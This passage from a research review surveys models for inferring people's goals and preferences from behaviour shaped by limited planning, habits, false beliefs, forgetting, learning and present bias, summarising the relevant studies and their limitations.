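The sum runs over all budgets. The term on the right is the probability that someone with reward function *R* who stops planning after *k* steps would choose action *a*. The observer looks for the reward function and the distribution of budgets that together best explain the behaviour. Many planning methods improve their answer step by step, so a search to depth 20 passes through every shallower depth. One run therefore covers all the budgets, which avoids a separate search for each one that would make the method very slow.

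Jacob and colleagues tested the approach in three settings. In the first, simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits of different value. Their model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model also assigned nearly the same β to all five agents, so it missed the only difference between them. The test was favourable because the agents planned exactly as Jacob and colleagues' model assumed.

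The second test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A speaker with no budget uses the ordinary word for the colour, while one with a larger budget notices that the word also fits another of the colours. The model predicted the intended colour no better than the alternatives, which were all correct about 83% of the time. Under the model, the weakest pairs of players could be described as using only the ordinary words, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned further.

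The third test used human chess games. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, which is good evidence that they measure something real. The model predicted human moves only slightly better than the alternatives, matching 44.2% of them, against 43.6% to 43.8% for a rival search model and 42.1% for one that imitated human moves without any search. Jacob and colleagues assumed that the players wanted to win. The chess result therefore shows that an observer can estimate how much people think when it already knows their goal, but the study did not test whether it can infer both from real chess games.

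*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on inferring a person's goal. In its model, a person plans only until her search budget runs out, then carries out the most promising partial plan she has found. She plans again when she reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens. The budget varies randomly each time she plans, and medium-sized budgets are the most common.

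Their algorithm, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, uses this model to infer a person's goal from their actions. It keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. After each action, it drops the guesses that fit badly and extends a plan only when the person has acted past the end of it. This saves a lot of computation, because the algorithm plans no further ahead than it assumes the person does, whereas a Boltzmann observer must first work out the best course of action for every possible goal from every situation.

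One test world contains three gems behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. An agent that wants the blue gem needs several keys. In one run, it uses its first key on the nearest door, which brings it closer to the gem but leaves it unable to reach it. Like a losing chess move, the mistake can't be undone. The algorithm still inferred that the agent wanted the blue gem, because it had walked past the door to the red gem and then used its key on the way to the blue one, as a short-sighted agent that wants the blue gem might do.

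Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at regular points in ten such runs, six of which were inefficient or failed. The algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann observer. In one run, the agent turned back to fetch a second key. People's judgements and the algorithm's probabilities then shifted to the blue gem, while the Boltzmann observer's still favoured the yellow one, because its model of random noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps.

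Eight people is a very small sample, and the result seems to conflict with a claim in Griffiths's talk. He reports that expected utility theory, which assumes perfect rationality, is a terrible model of how people act but a good model of how people think *other* people will act. If so, people generally underestimate each other's limits. Perhaps they do better when they can see the whole maze and the failure is obvious.

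Results in larger tests were mixed. Three quarters of the way through a simulated computer attack with 20 possible goals, the algorithm ranked the right goal first in 87% of cases. The Boltzmann observer did so in only 5%, because it couldn't finish its calculations in such a large world. When the researchers gave it the situations that would come up in advance, it was right every time. On a small taxi problem, the ordinary Boltzmann observer was better, at 92% against 67%. Much of the algorithm's advantage therefore comes from needing less computation, and less of it from modelling people more accurately. When real people played two of the games, the algorithm identified their goals 79% and 73% of the time, though nobody had fitted the model to them.

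The tests used short lists of 3 to 20 possible goals. The researchers name this as a limitation, since the goals people can have are endless. They also treated every goal as final, whereas people pursue many goals only as steps towards others.

### Plans made of subgoals

People also keep planning manageable by breaking it into parts. Russell describes people as working inside nested routines, and *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models a similar idea formally. In its model, a person chooses among *options* with Boltzmann noise. An option can be a single action or a practised routine of many actions, such as taking a taxi. Once the person has chosen a routine, they carry it out reliably.

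Someone crossing a city may consider only walking or taking a taxi, since these have worked before, and choose the taxi without ever thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would have been quicker. An observer who assumes she considered every possible action would have to explain why she preferred the taxi to the bicycle, and might conclude that she enjoys taxi rides.

Cundy and Filan tested this on a taxi driver in a small grid of streets. The driver is good at getting to certain places, such as a workplace next to one of the drop-off points, and sometimes goes there first because the route is familiar. A few streets might also be pleasant to drive along, and the observer has to work out which from about 6.7 million possibilities. An observer who assumed ordinary noisy planning became more confident that the true answer was wrong as it saw more trips, because it took the driver's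 systematic detours as evidence of pleasant streets that did not exist. An observer who knew the driver's routines became confident in the true answer. Even with only a rough idea of the possible routines, an observer gave the true answer a probability of 0.55 after five trips, compared with less than 0.03 for one that assumed no routines.

With real people the improvement was smaller. In the online game Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. Cundy and Filan tried to tell a player's target from another article at the same distance, using only the links clicked so far. Adding routines for reaching popular pages raised accuracy from 62% to 66%. The best fit had around 150 routines, which they find plausible as the number of topics a player knows well. But the method must consider every way of dividing a person's actions into routines, and the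 number of ways grows exponentially. Cundy and Filan describe the remaining difficulties as daunting.

The three studies date from 2018 to 2023, and all of them use small artificial worlds or games. Some later work comes from signal processing. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies decision-makers who choose what to observe as well as what to do, and how an outsider could infer both what they want and the penalty they attach to observing longer before they act. His main example is an enemy radar rather than a person. He computes a set of utility functions that would explain the data instead of one best estimate. He also shows how a radar could hide its purpose by acting less intelligently than it can, so apparent limits may not be real.

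### Resource rationality

These models leave open why a person searches to one depth rather than another. An observer who can pick any budget and any set of routines can explain almost any behaviour. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) start from the problem that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour, so psychologists need a principle for choosing among them. They propose *resource rationality*, which means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation.

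The idea has a precursor in AI. Russell and others defined a *bounded-optimal* program as one that performs at least as well as any other program that the same machine could run. A perfectly rational chess player does not exist, but a bounded-optimal one does by definition, since some program must be the best available. Applied to people, the principle says that a person should use the method of thinking *m* that maximises

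E[utility of the resulting action | *m*] − cost(*m*)

where the cost covers the time and effort that the method takes.

Suppose a player blunders 40% of the time if she looks one move ahead, and each further move of look-ahead halves that rate. A win is worth 10 to her, and the effort of looking each further move ahead is equivalent to losing 0.6. Going from one move to two gains 20% of 10, or 2. Going to three gains 1, and going to four gains only 0.5, which is less than the effort. She should therefore stop at three, where she blunders one time in ten. If the win is worth 100, she should look seven moves ahead. So the theory predicts that people think harder when more is at stake, which fits the larger budgets that Jacob and colleagues found in slower games and against stronger opponents.

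A player who values a win at 100 and the effort of each move of look-ahead at −6 also stops at three moves, because only the ratio of the two values matters. If a player looks ahead too little, an observer can't tell from that alone whether she cares little about winning or finds thinking very tiring. The same ambiguity exists between β and the scale of the rewards.

Griffiths's main example concerns a different kind of thinking. People greatly overestimate the chances of shark attacks, plane crashes and other extreme events. Someone might decide whether to do something by imagining a few possible outcomes and averaging how good they are. The most obvious way to do this is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability, but it works badly because it can take far too much thinking to reach an easy decision, such as refusing to play Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers,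 the probability that *s* imagined outcomes all miss the bullet is (5/6)^*s*, so it takes 38 of them to have a 99.9% chance of including the bullet and 51 to have a 99.99% chance. (In the talk, Griffiths pairs 51 with 99.9%, but the paper he is describing has 99.99%.)

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, work out a better way to imagine outcomes. Let *p*(*o*) be the true probability of outcome *o*, *u*(*o*) its utility, and *q*(*o*) the probability that the person imagines it. Because she imagines some outcomes too often, she corrects for this by giving each one a weight of *p*(*o*)/*q*(*o*) in the average. Her estimate can go wrong in two ways. It can be *biased*, meaning wrong on average, or it can have high *variance*, meaning that it swings widely depending on which outcomes happened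 to come to mind. As the number of imagined outcomes grows, the error due to bias shrinks faster than the error due to variance, so Lieder and colleagues look for the *q* with the smallest variance, which is approximately

(1/*s*) × Σ *p*(*o*)² × (*u*(*o*) − *E*)² / *q*(*o*)

Here *E* is the true expected utility. The values of *q* have to add up to one, so making one outcome more likely to come to mind makes another less likely. At the best *q*, no such shift lowers the total, which requires *p*(*o*)² × (*u*(*o*) − *E*)² / *q*(*o*)² to be the same for every outcome. Taking square roots gives

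*q*(*o*) ∝ *p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*) − *E*|

The person doesn't know *E* because she is trying to estimate it. If she has no reason to expect a gain rather than a loss, zero is a natural guess, and the rule becomes probability times absolute utility. People who follow this rule will think of extreme outcomes much more often than those outcomes happen.

For Russian roulette, Lieder and colleagues set the thrill of surviving at +1 and death at −1 billion. With these numbers, the first outcome that comes to mind is death in all but about five cases in a billion, so imagining one outcome is enough to make the right decision. The estimate is still six times too pessimistic, because it treats death as certain when its probability is one in six. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, someone who imagines outcomes in proportion to their probability would need to imagine nearly 700,000 to have an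 even chance of thinking of it.

To test the prediction, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme participants found an event, the more they tended to overestimate how common it was, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. Participants overestimated murder by a factor of about 160 and slightly underestimated headaches.

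In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned the odds of gambles by experience acted as if rare outcomes were less common than they were. The effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme, which is the direction Lieder and colleagues would predict, but rarity had a considerably larger influence than extremeness. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior* (2025), by contrast, people who could choose what to sample from a lopsided set of numbers looked at the rare ones too often. An observer therefore can't assume that people always exaggerate unlikely disasters. It needs to know how they learned about them and how much they thought before choosing.

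Suppose a person on holiday refuses to go snorkelling because of sharks, and she treats an attack as a hundred times more likely than it is. An observer who assumes she uses the true probability will conclude that she dreads an attack at least a hundred times more than it would actually take to make her refuse. A machine that made this mistake might go much too far to protect her from tiny risks. An observer can also make the opposite mistake. When Griffiths gave his talk, the historian of science Peter Galison described friends and relatives who had gone swimming, while there were seals in the water, near a beach where a shark had attacked someone two days earlier. Their risk really was higher than average, so an observer would have been wrong to attribute any worry they had to the usual exaggeration.

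Limited look-ahead can make other biases useful too. Griffiths describes someone who is choosing a twenty-year career but can plan only five years ahead. This person does better if she is over-optimistic. An accurate planner would never try an unlikely path whose main rewards lie fifteen years off, because she can't see that far ahead. An optimist tries several such paths, fails at most of them, and sometimes reaches the rewards of one. Judged over five years, her choices look foolish, and an observer might conclude that she doesn't mind failing.

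Limited look-ahead can also explain why people set subgoals. Griffiths notes that someone who could see arbitrarily far ahead would not need them, since she could follow the best policy from start to finish. A planner breaks a problem into parts when she has too little computation to solve it whole. So an observer who sees a person working hard to get a key should be slow to conclude that she values the key itself, since getting it may be only a subgoal.

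### Objections to resource rationality

*Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans* (Rahnev, 2020), a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, objects that the article sometimes moves from a method to a claim about people. A psychologist can reasonably ask what the best use of limited resources would be and compare it with what people do, but it doesn't follow that people make the best use of their resources.

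If an analyst inferring someone's values can decide how burdensome thinking is for that person after seeing the behaviour, nearly any behaviour will look like the best use of limited resources. A player who overlooks a checkmate in one move can be resource-rational if thinking is painful enough for her. To make the theory testable, the analyst has to measure this burden in advance, for example by checking how a person's accuracy changes with the time available, and then use it to predict new behaviour.

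Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method but rejects resource rationality as a standard for how people *ought* to think. An observer can largely avoid this dispute, because it only needs to know how a person actually reasons. A machine that helps people can't avoid it so easily. Suppose a player sensibly stops searching after three moves and then loses. Arguably she made no mistake, since she used her time well, but she would still have preferred to win, and a machine with computation to spare could have shown her the checkmate. Even if her method was rational, that is no reason to conclude that she wanted to lose.

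Haas and Klein (2020), in *Holistic resource-rational analysis*, argue that resource-rational analysis leaves out competition between mental processes for the same resources, whether within a single episode, over a person's development or over the evolution of the species. A chess player who is also worrying about her rent has less attention to spare for the game. An observer who watches only the board would see her looking fewer moves ahead for no apparent reason, and might wrongly conclude that she has stopped caring about the result.

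In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as an advance in method that extends rational models to the processes of thought, to why those processes differ between people and change over time, and to how people could improve them. This claim is more modest than the one Rahnev and Colombo attack, and inferring goals requires nothing stronger. An observer who starts by assuming that people use their time fairly well, and drops that assumption when the evidence is against it, is still better off than one who starts by assuming that mistakes are random noise. For example, the first observer will expect a beginner to miss a distant checkmate but see one that is a single move away.

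After Griffiths's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod raised the different problem of people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know that it harms their health. He said this is "not a question of limited calculation", but it still doesn't serve their interests. Griffiths replied that he didn't claim limited calculation explains every case. He added that if people's strategies are already good given their limits, it makes more sense to change their surroundings than to try to correct how they think. Axelrod answered that one could also give people more resources, for example by teaching them calculus so they can reason about rates of change, and Griffiths agreed that this could change their strategies.

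Griffiths had an example closer to Axelrod's. His group built a system for people who procrastinate, meaning that they put off work whose reward is far away. The person states a long-term goal, a computer works out the best route to it, and the system spreads the distant reward over the steps along the way. Even someone who looks only one step ahead will then reach the goal, and Griffiths says the system reduced procrastination. That is encouraging, but the system depends on the person stating the goal. The result also doesn't show why people procrastinate, because nearer rewards would help both people who can't see far ahead and people who can but give in anyway.

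A person who eats too much sugar may be making a mistake that has some cause other than limited look-ahead. She can describe the harm accurately, so thinking for longer would tell her nothing new. An observer that could explain errors only by limited look-ahead would have to conclude either that she doesn't foresee the harm, even though she can describe it, or that she wants the sugar more than she wants her health.

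## False beliefs, forgetting and learning

A person who eats too much sugar may know all the relevant facts, but other mistakes come from false beliefs. If Nora leaves without her umbrella because she read yesterday's forecast, thinking further ahead wouldn't help her. Such mistakes make it hard for an observer to infer what someone wants, because an action depends on beliefs as well as wants, and the observer sees neither.

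The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong shows how much beliefs can matter with a poker example he credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two specific cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised. Alice has no money left to raise him back, so she can either call and compare hands or fold and give up the pot.

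Alice may think Bob is very unlikely to hold those two cards. Or she may have noticed how confidently he has played, and think he probably does. She may want to win as much money as possible, or she may want to go home with Bob and think that he will be more receptive if she lets him win. That gives four combinations:

| | Thinks she has the better hand | Thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
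| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

If Alice calls, either she wants to win and expects to, or she wants to lose and expects to. If she folds, she wants one outcome and expects the other. Either action rules out two of the four combinations, but she could still want either outcome and expect either outcome.

How much an observer learns about what Alice wants depends on what it already thinks about her beliefs. Let *q* be the probability that Alice thinks she has the better hand, whatever she wants. She calls with probability *q* if she wants the money and 1 − *q* if she wants to lose. A call therefore multiplies the odds that she wants the money by *q* / (1 − *q*), and a fold divides them by the same factor. With *q* at 0.9, an observer who starts 90% sure that she wants the money becomes 99% sure if she calls and 50% sure if she folds. With *q* at 0.5,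 the observer learns nothing about what she wants from either action.

Armstrong thinks more evidence may not help. If Alice played aggressively in earlier hands, she may have wanted money, or she may have thought Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not work either, since people have strong reasons to lie about both poker and attraction. Giving her more possible actions would distinguish these four combinations, but a realistic observer would then also have to consider more beliefs and motives. The example is an instance of a general theorem that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how they pursue it.

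Few poker players want to lose, so an observer who inferred from Alice's call that she wanted to win would usually be right. But the observer would be relying on what it knew about poker players before she acted.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

People explain each other's behaviour by inferring beliefs and desires, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. The natural explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly believes the library is open. But he might be almost sure it is closed and need the book so badly that the walk is worth it anyway. That explanation is more plausible if he arrives at midnight on Saturday than at noon on Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he probably knows the library is closed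 and has come to use the night drop box.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested a fuller version of the model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the Lebanese truck in the other spot. Then he goes back to the Korean truck.

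People who watched this judged that the student wanted Mexican food most, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Suppose each step takes 1 off the value of a meal to him, and the far spot is ten steps beyond the Korean truck. His walk back from the Lebanese truck then shows that he values Korean food at least 10 more than Lebanese. So he can't have gone around the building for Lebanese food, and must have hoped for the Mexican truck. If he was certain it was there, the trip made sense as long as he valued Mexican food at least 10 more than Korean. If he thought there was a 50% chance, he had to value it at least 30 more, because he would have to walk back if he was wrong. At a 20% chance, he had to value it at least 90 more. His walk alone therefore doesn't determine how likely he thought the truck was to be there or how much he wanted Mexican food.

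The model replaces these sharp limits with probabilities. For a single action, it computes

Pr(beliefs, desires, what he sees, situation | action) ∝ Pr(action | new beliefs, desires) × Pr(new beliefs | what he sees, old beliefs) × Pr(what he sees | situation) × prior

The prior spreads probability almost evenly over a grid of possible desires and starting beliefs. The student sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. He then chooses an action by the Boltzmann formula, valuing each one according to his own beliefs.

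Sixteen people watched 73 such scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the far spot. The model's answers correlated at 0.91 with their ratings of desires and 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were reached only 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. A third model, which used only the direction the student moved and no mental states, matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did. It reached only 0.62 for desires, even with ten weights fitted to the data.

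These figures measure the model's agreement with human judgements rather than its accuracy, because the cartoon students had no real desires to infer. Baker and colleagues also chose β to fit the participants' judgements. Most of the agreement about desires came from differences between seven broad types of scenario, and within a type the model's predictions barely tracked people's ratings.

The comparison excluded five further scenarios in which the student took the long way around the building, a route that no combination of beliefs and desires could justify. The test therefore covered people who plan well from false beliefs, but not the clearest cases of bad planning. The model also does not include temptation, which other researchers have combined with false beliefs in experiments about choosing restaurants.

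A second experiment reversed the problem. Participants knew that the agent preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but they couldn't see where the three food carts were, and the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, the agent sees the north cart, walks on until he can see the west one, and then returns to the north. He must have seen the Burmese cart first, gone on in the hope of Afghani food, found that cart closed, and come back. Participants and the model both reached this conclusion, and their judgements had a correlation of 0.91 over 19 scenarios. So behaviour is quite informative about what a person saw when the observer knows what the person wants.

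Wu, Baker and colleagues, in *Joint inferences of belief and desire from facial expressions*, point out that facial reactions to events may also reveal mental states that actions leave ambiguous. If the student looks disappointed when he sees the Lebanese truck, for example, an observer can infer that he hoped for a different one without waiting for him to turn around.

Joint inference takes a lot of computation because the observer has to consider every pairing of a belief with a desire. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), which extends the approach to statements about what others believe, reduces the computation by assuming that the agent knows its surroundings perfectly. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting situation. After each new action, it multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of that action under that combination.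 This works when only the observer is ignorant, but it can't explain actions based on false beliefs, such as Harold's trip to a library he didn't know was locked.

### A wrong picture of how things work

The student was wrong about where a truck was, but people can also be wrong about what their own actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, mention drivers who skid on icy roads and a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. In the video game Lunar Lander, the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A player who expects the craft to stop soon after she stops firing will let go too late and drift past the flags. To an observer who assumes she understands the physics, she seems to be aiming for a spot beyond them.

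Reddy and colleagues assume that people act nearly optimally, with Boltzmann noise, in the world as they imagine it. The value of action *a* in situation *s* is then

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × (*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ × *V*(*s*′))

The sum runs over all possible next situations *s*′. *T* is the probability the person gives each one, *R* is the reward, *V* is the value of carrying on from there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Her actions are evidence about *Q*, which depends on both *T* and *R*. Most earlier methods assumed that *T* matched the real effects of her actions and solved for *R*. Reddy and colleagues first watch a person do tasks with known goals and solve for *T*. They then use that *T* to infer what she wants in new tasks.

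Watching a player do one known task is not enough to infer what she believes the buttons do. If she always heads for the same flags, her behaviour fits the belief that every button takes the craft straight there. When she has to reach several different places, no such belief fits all of her behaviour. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the possible beliefs by assuming that whatever the player expects a button to do, one of the buttons really does.

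In simulations with users who misunderstood their controls, a standard IRL method learned the wrong rewards when it assumed that they understood them, and accurate rewards when it used the recovered beliefs. The researchers then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, and the recovered beliefs explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. For each button press, the program used these beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then took the action that would actually move it there. This is evidence that real people's errors can be systematic enough to learn and correct. But the researchers tested whether the method can infer rewards only in simulations, and it first needs tasks with known goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did when they measured β. Reddy and colleagues note that learning the beliefs without known rewards is possible in principle but usually too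 difficult in practice.

### Forgetting

People can also forget things they once knew. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) describe someone who looks for a phone in several seemingly irrelevant places because their memory of where it is has faded. This search may be sensible given the faulty memory, even if it looks random to an observer.

In one model of forgetting, memory is a list of past observations. At every step, each stored observation of an important object has a probability θ of being replaced by a blank. The person then forms beliefs from the remaining observations and acts on those beliefs according to the Boltzmann formula. Forgetting one observation can therefore change everything the person had concluded from it.

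The test was a maze shaped like a T. A simulated agent starts in the corridor. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward if it goes to the arm of the T that shows the same object. It earns more for arriving sooner. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of several values of θ:

- With perfect memory (θ = 0), the agent takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the right arm.
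- At θ = 0.4, it spends longer looking at the object before it leaves.
- At θ = 0.7, it sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- With no memory (θ = 1), it skips the room and turns at random.

A forgetful agent benefits from looking for longer. At θ = 0.4, a single observation survives three rounds of decay with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If the agent looks on three consecutive steps, the chance that at least one observation survives the same delay is about 37%. An observer who assumed perfect memory might well conclude that the agent lingers in the bottom room and returns to it because it likes the room.

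To estimate θ, the observer keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, a collection of simulated memories the agent might now have. Each simulated memory implies a belief, and each belief makes some actions more likely than others. After every action, the observer gives more weight to the candidates that made it more likely. The average estimate had lost 90% of its initial error after 45 steps and was within 0.01 of the true θ after 100. In the plotted example, the observer at first could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both values lead to similar behaviour.

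They then gave the estimates to a simulated assistant that could do nothing, remind the agent of what it had seen, or tell it what to do. Reminders carried a small penalty and instructions a larger one. The assistant mostly left agents with good memories alone and gave moderately forgetful ones reminders and some instructions. It relied more on instructions when θ was 0.9 or higher, because those agents would forget a reminder at once.

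These results are encouraging but cover a narrow case. Every user was simulated and forgot in exactly the way the observer assumed, and the observer knew the agent's goal and how the maze worked. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. Nobody has shown that this method can infer a real person's goal and forgetfulness together.

### People who are still finding out what they like

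Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same while the observer watches. That assumption fails for someone who is still learning about the world or about their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film recommendation system whose user tries several genres before deciding that she likes thrillers most. Her early choices are poor evidence of what she enjoys, because she doesn't know yet.

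One study models a learner who chooses repeatedly and finds out how rewarding each choice was, while an observer sees only the choices. It proves what the observer can infer under two different assumptions about how people learn.

A *no-regret learner* has an average regret per choice that shrinks towards zero as she makes more choices. She may make any mistakes early on, provided that they become rare or trivial. A *converging Boltzmann learner* always chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using an estimate of the rewards that gets closer to the truth over time.

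The researchers also distinguish three things that an observer might try to learn, and ask whether its average error shrinks to zero:

| What the observer tries to learn | From a no-regret learner | From a converging Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| How often a Boltzmann chooser with the true rewards would take each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
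| The reward of every action | Impossible | Possible |

The entries are the same whether the learner faces one choice over and over or moves between different situations.

The impossibility proof is based on a user who watches a thriller every night. She may like only thrillers or like everything equally, and she has no regret in either case. With two genres, her rewards could be (1, 0) or (½, ½). These are about 0.71 apart, so any guess the observer makes on any night will be off by at least 0.35 in one of the two cases. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because she behaves the same way in both cases.

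The observer can still learn her best action by simply predicting that it is whatever she did last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, following these predictions earns a total reward at most 1 lower than her own choices did. But this method only imitates her one night late, so it copies all her early mistakes. The observer learns that she should watch thrillers, but not what to suggest when there are none left.

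A Boltzmann learner reveals more about her preferences because she keeps making mistakes even after she has learned what she likes. If β is 1 and she watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the observer can infer from the logarithms of these proportions that a thriller is worth 0.69 more to her than a comedy, and a comedy 1.1 more than a documentary. Her early choices distort the proportions, but their effect fades as she learns, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error goes to zero. The observer must know β, and it can recover only the differences between rewards, so it must set their overall level by convention.

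The open cases concern the Boltzmann learner. The researchers conjecture that an observer could match the proportions in which she eventually picks each option, with a total error that grows only as the square root of the number of choices. They prove that such a guarantee would also apply to finding her best action. A weaker result already follows for a single repeated choice, since an observer whose estimate of every reward is within 0.1 of the truth will pick an option at most 0.2 worse than the best. But the proved bound on those estimates becomes very loose when the learner rarely picks some of the options, a problem the conjectured guarantee would avoid.

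Both models assume that the learner eventually learns. The person in Russell's example who avoids durian never learns whether she likes it, because she never tries it. If she would have loved it, her average regret doesn't shrink, and none of the guarantees apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to estimate the rewards perfectly, which people can't do because their minds are limited.

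### When beliefs can be recovered

Economists have long tried to infer preferences from sequences of choices, in a field called *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust (2026) review this field alongside inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that even a complete record of how often a person takes each action in each situation does not, in general, determine both the person's rewards and their beliefs.

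Suppose a person chooses between two actions in each of ten situations. The observer's record consists of ten numbers, the probabilities of the person taking the first action in each situation. From these, the observer has to infer a reward for each of the 20 pairs of situation and action, and the person's beliefs about which situation will follow each pair. Each set of beliefs takes nine numbers, so there are 200 unknowns in total, 20 for rewards and 180 for beliefs.

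Economists can reduce the unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate people's beliefs from what really happens, but still needs further assumptions to infer their rewards. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. It rules out Harold, the misguided lunar pilots and everyone else who is mistaken about the world.

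The alternative is to assume the rewards are known and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust's example is professional tennis, where a server earns a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Researchers can then work out from a player's serves how he thinks the direction of a serve affects his chance of winning. They still have to restrict what he might believe, because the ten numbers in the small example above could not determine 180 beliefs either.

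Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, calculated the best serving strategy for each player and found that most elite servers would win significantly more often if they used it. If an observer assumes that the servers know their own chances of winning with each serve, the observer has to explain in some other way why they don't use the best strategy, perhaps by supposing that they enjoy serving to one side. An observer who is sure that they want to win can instead explain it by false beliefs about those chances.

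That explanation depends on the observer being right about what the server wants. A player with a sore shoulder might avoid his best serve and accept a slightly lower chance of winning. An observer who was certain that he cared only about winning would then wrongly conclude that he held a false belief.

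## Temptation, changing plans and short-term approval

At night, fetching her umbrella from upstairs seems a small nuisance to Nora, and she resolves to take it the next day. In the morning, when she has to fetch it at once, the nuisance seems bigger, so she gives in to temptation and leaves it there. Neither a false belief nor limited look-ahead explains this. An observer who saw only the morning would conclude that she doesn't much mind getting wet, even though her resolution suggested that she does.

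### How a preference reverses

Economists usually assume *exponential discounting*, meaning that a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. On this assumption the passing of time never changes anyone's mind, because bringing two rewards a week closer raises the value of both by the same proportion. Psychologists who worked with animals in the 1960s and 1970s proposed *hyperbolic discounting* instead, in which the present value of a reward is

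value / (1 + *k* × delay)

and *k* measures how impatient the person is.

Suppose *k* is 0.2 per day. Someone who can have 100 today or 110 tomorrow takes the 100, since the 110 is worth only 110 / 1.2, or 91.7, to her now. If she can have 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31, she prefers the 110, which is worth 15.3 to her now against 14.3 for the 100. But five days before the first reward is due, both are worth 50 to her, and after that she switches to preferring the 100.

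An observer who assumes exponential discounting and sees her take the 100 must conclude that tomorrow counts at most 91% as much to her as today. Over a year, that rate would shrink any reward to less than a trillionth of its value, so the observer would think she cares almost nothing about next year. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, make the same argument with a milder case. An exponential discounter who cared just 1% more about today than tomorrow would care about 40 times more about today than about the same day next year, which is true of nobody. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer a simpler formula to the hyperbolic one, with a single *present-bias factor* below 1 that multiplies the value of everything later than now. To estimate it, an analyst needs some choices between now and later, and others between two later dates. A household that borrows on credit cards while saving for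 retirement makes both kinds of choice.

They also warn that discounting applies to enjoyment and effort, not payments. A person with savings can spend money today whichever payment she picks, so her choice between two dated payments is weak evidence of how impatient she is. The 100 and 110 above are best read as amounts of enjoyment.

Many experiments have used money anyway, and Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, show that the hyperbolic pattern these experiments find can come from mistakes in arithmetic. They asked people to value, say, $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times, with the result paid immediately. The right answer is about $30.60, and impatience has no bearing on it. Participants undervalued payments that shrank only a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. An analyst who read their answers as impatience would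 have estimated a present-bias factor of 0.85. In ordinary choices about delayed money, people who were confident in their answers discounted almost exponentially. So an observer who sees a hyperbolic pattern may be looking at a person with limited time and attention (the subject of resource rationality) who isn't tempted at all. Other evidence still supports real present bias. Experiments that postpone both payments by the same amount avoid the distortion, and O'Donoghue and Rabin cite a study that found present bias when people chose when to do unpleasant work, but not when they chose between payments.

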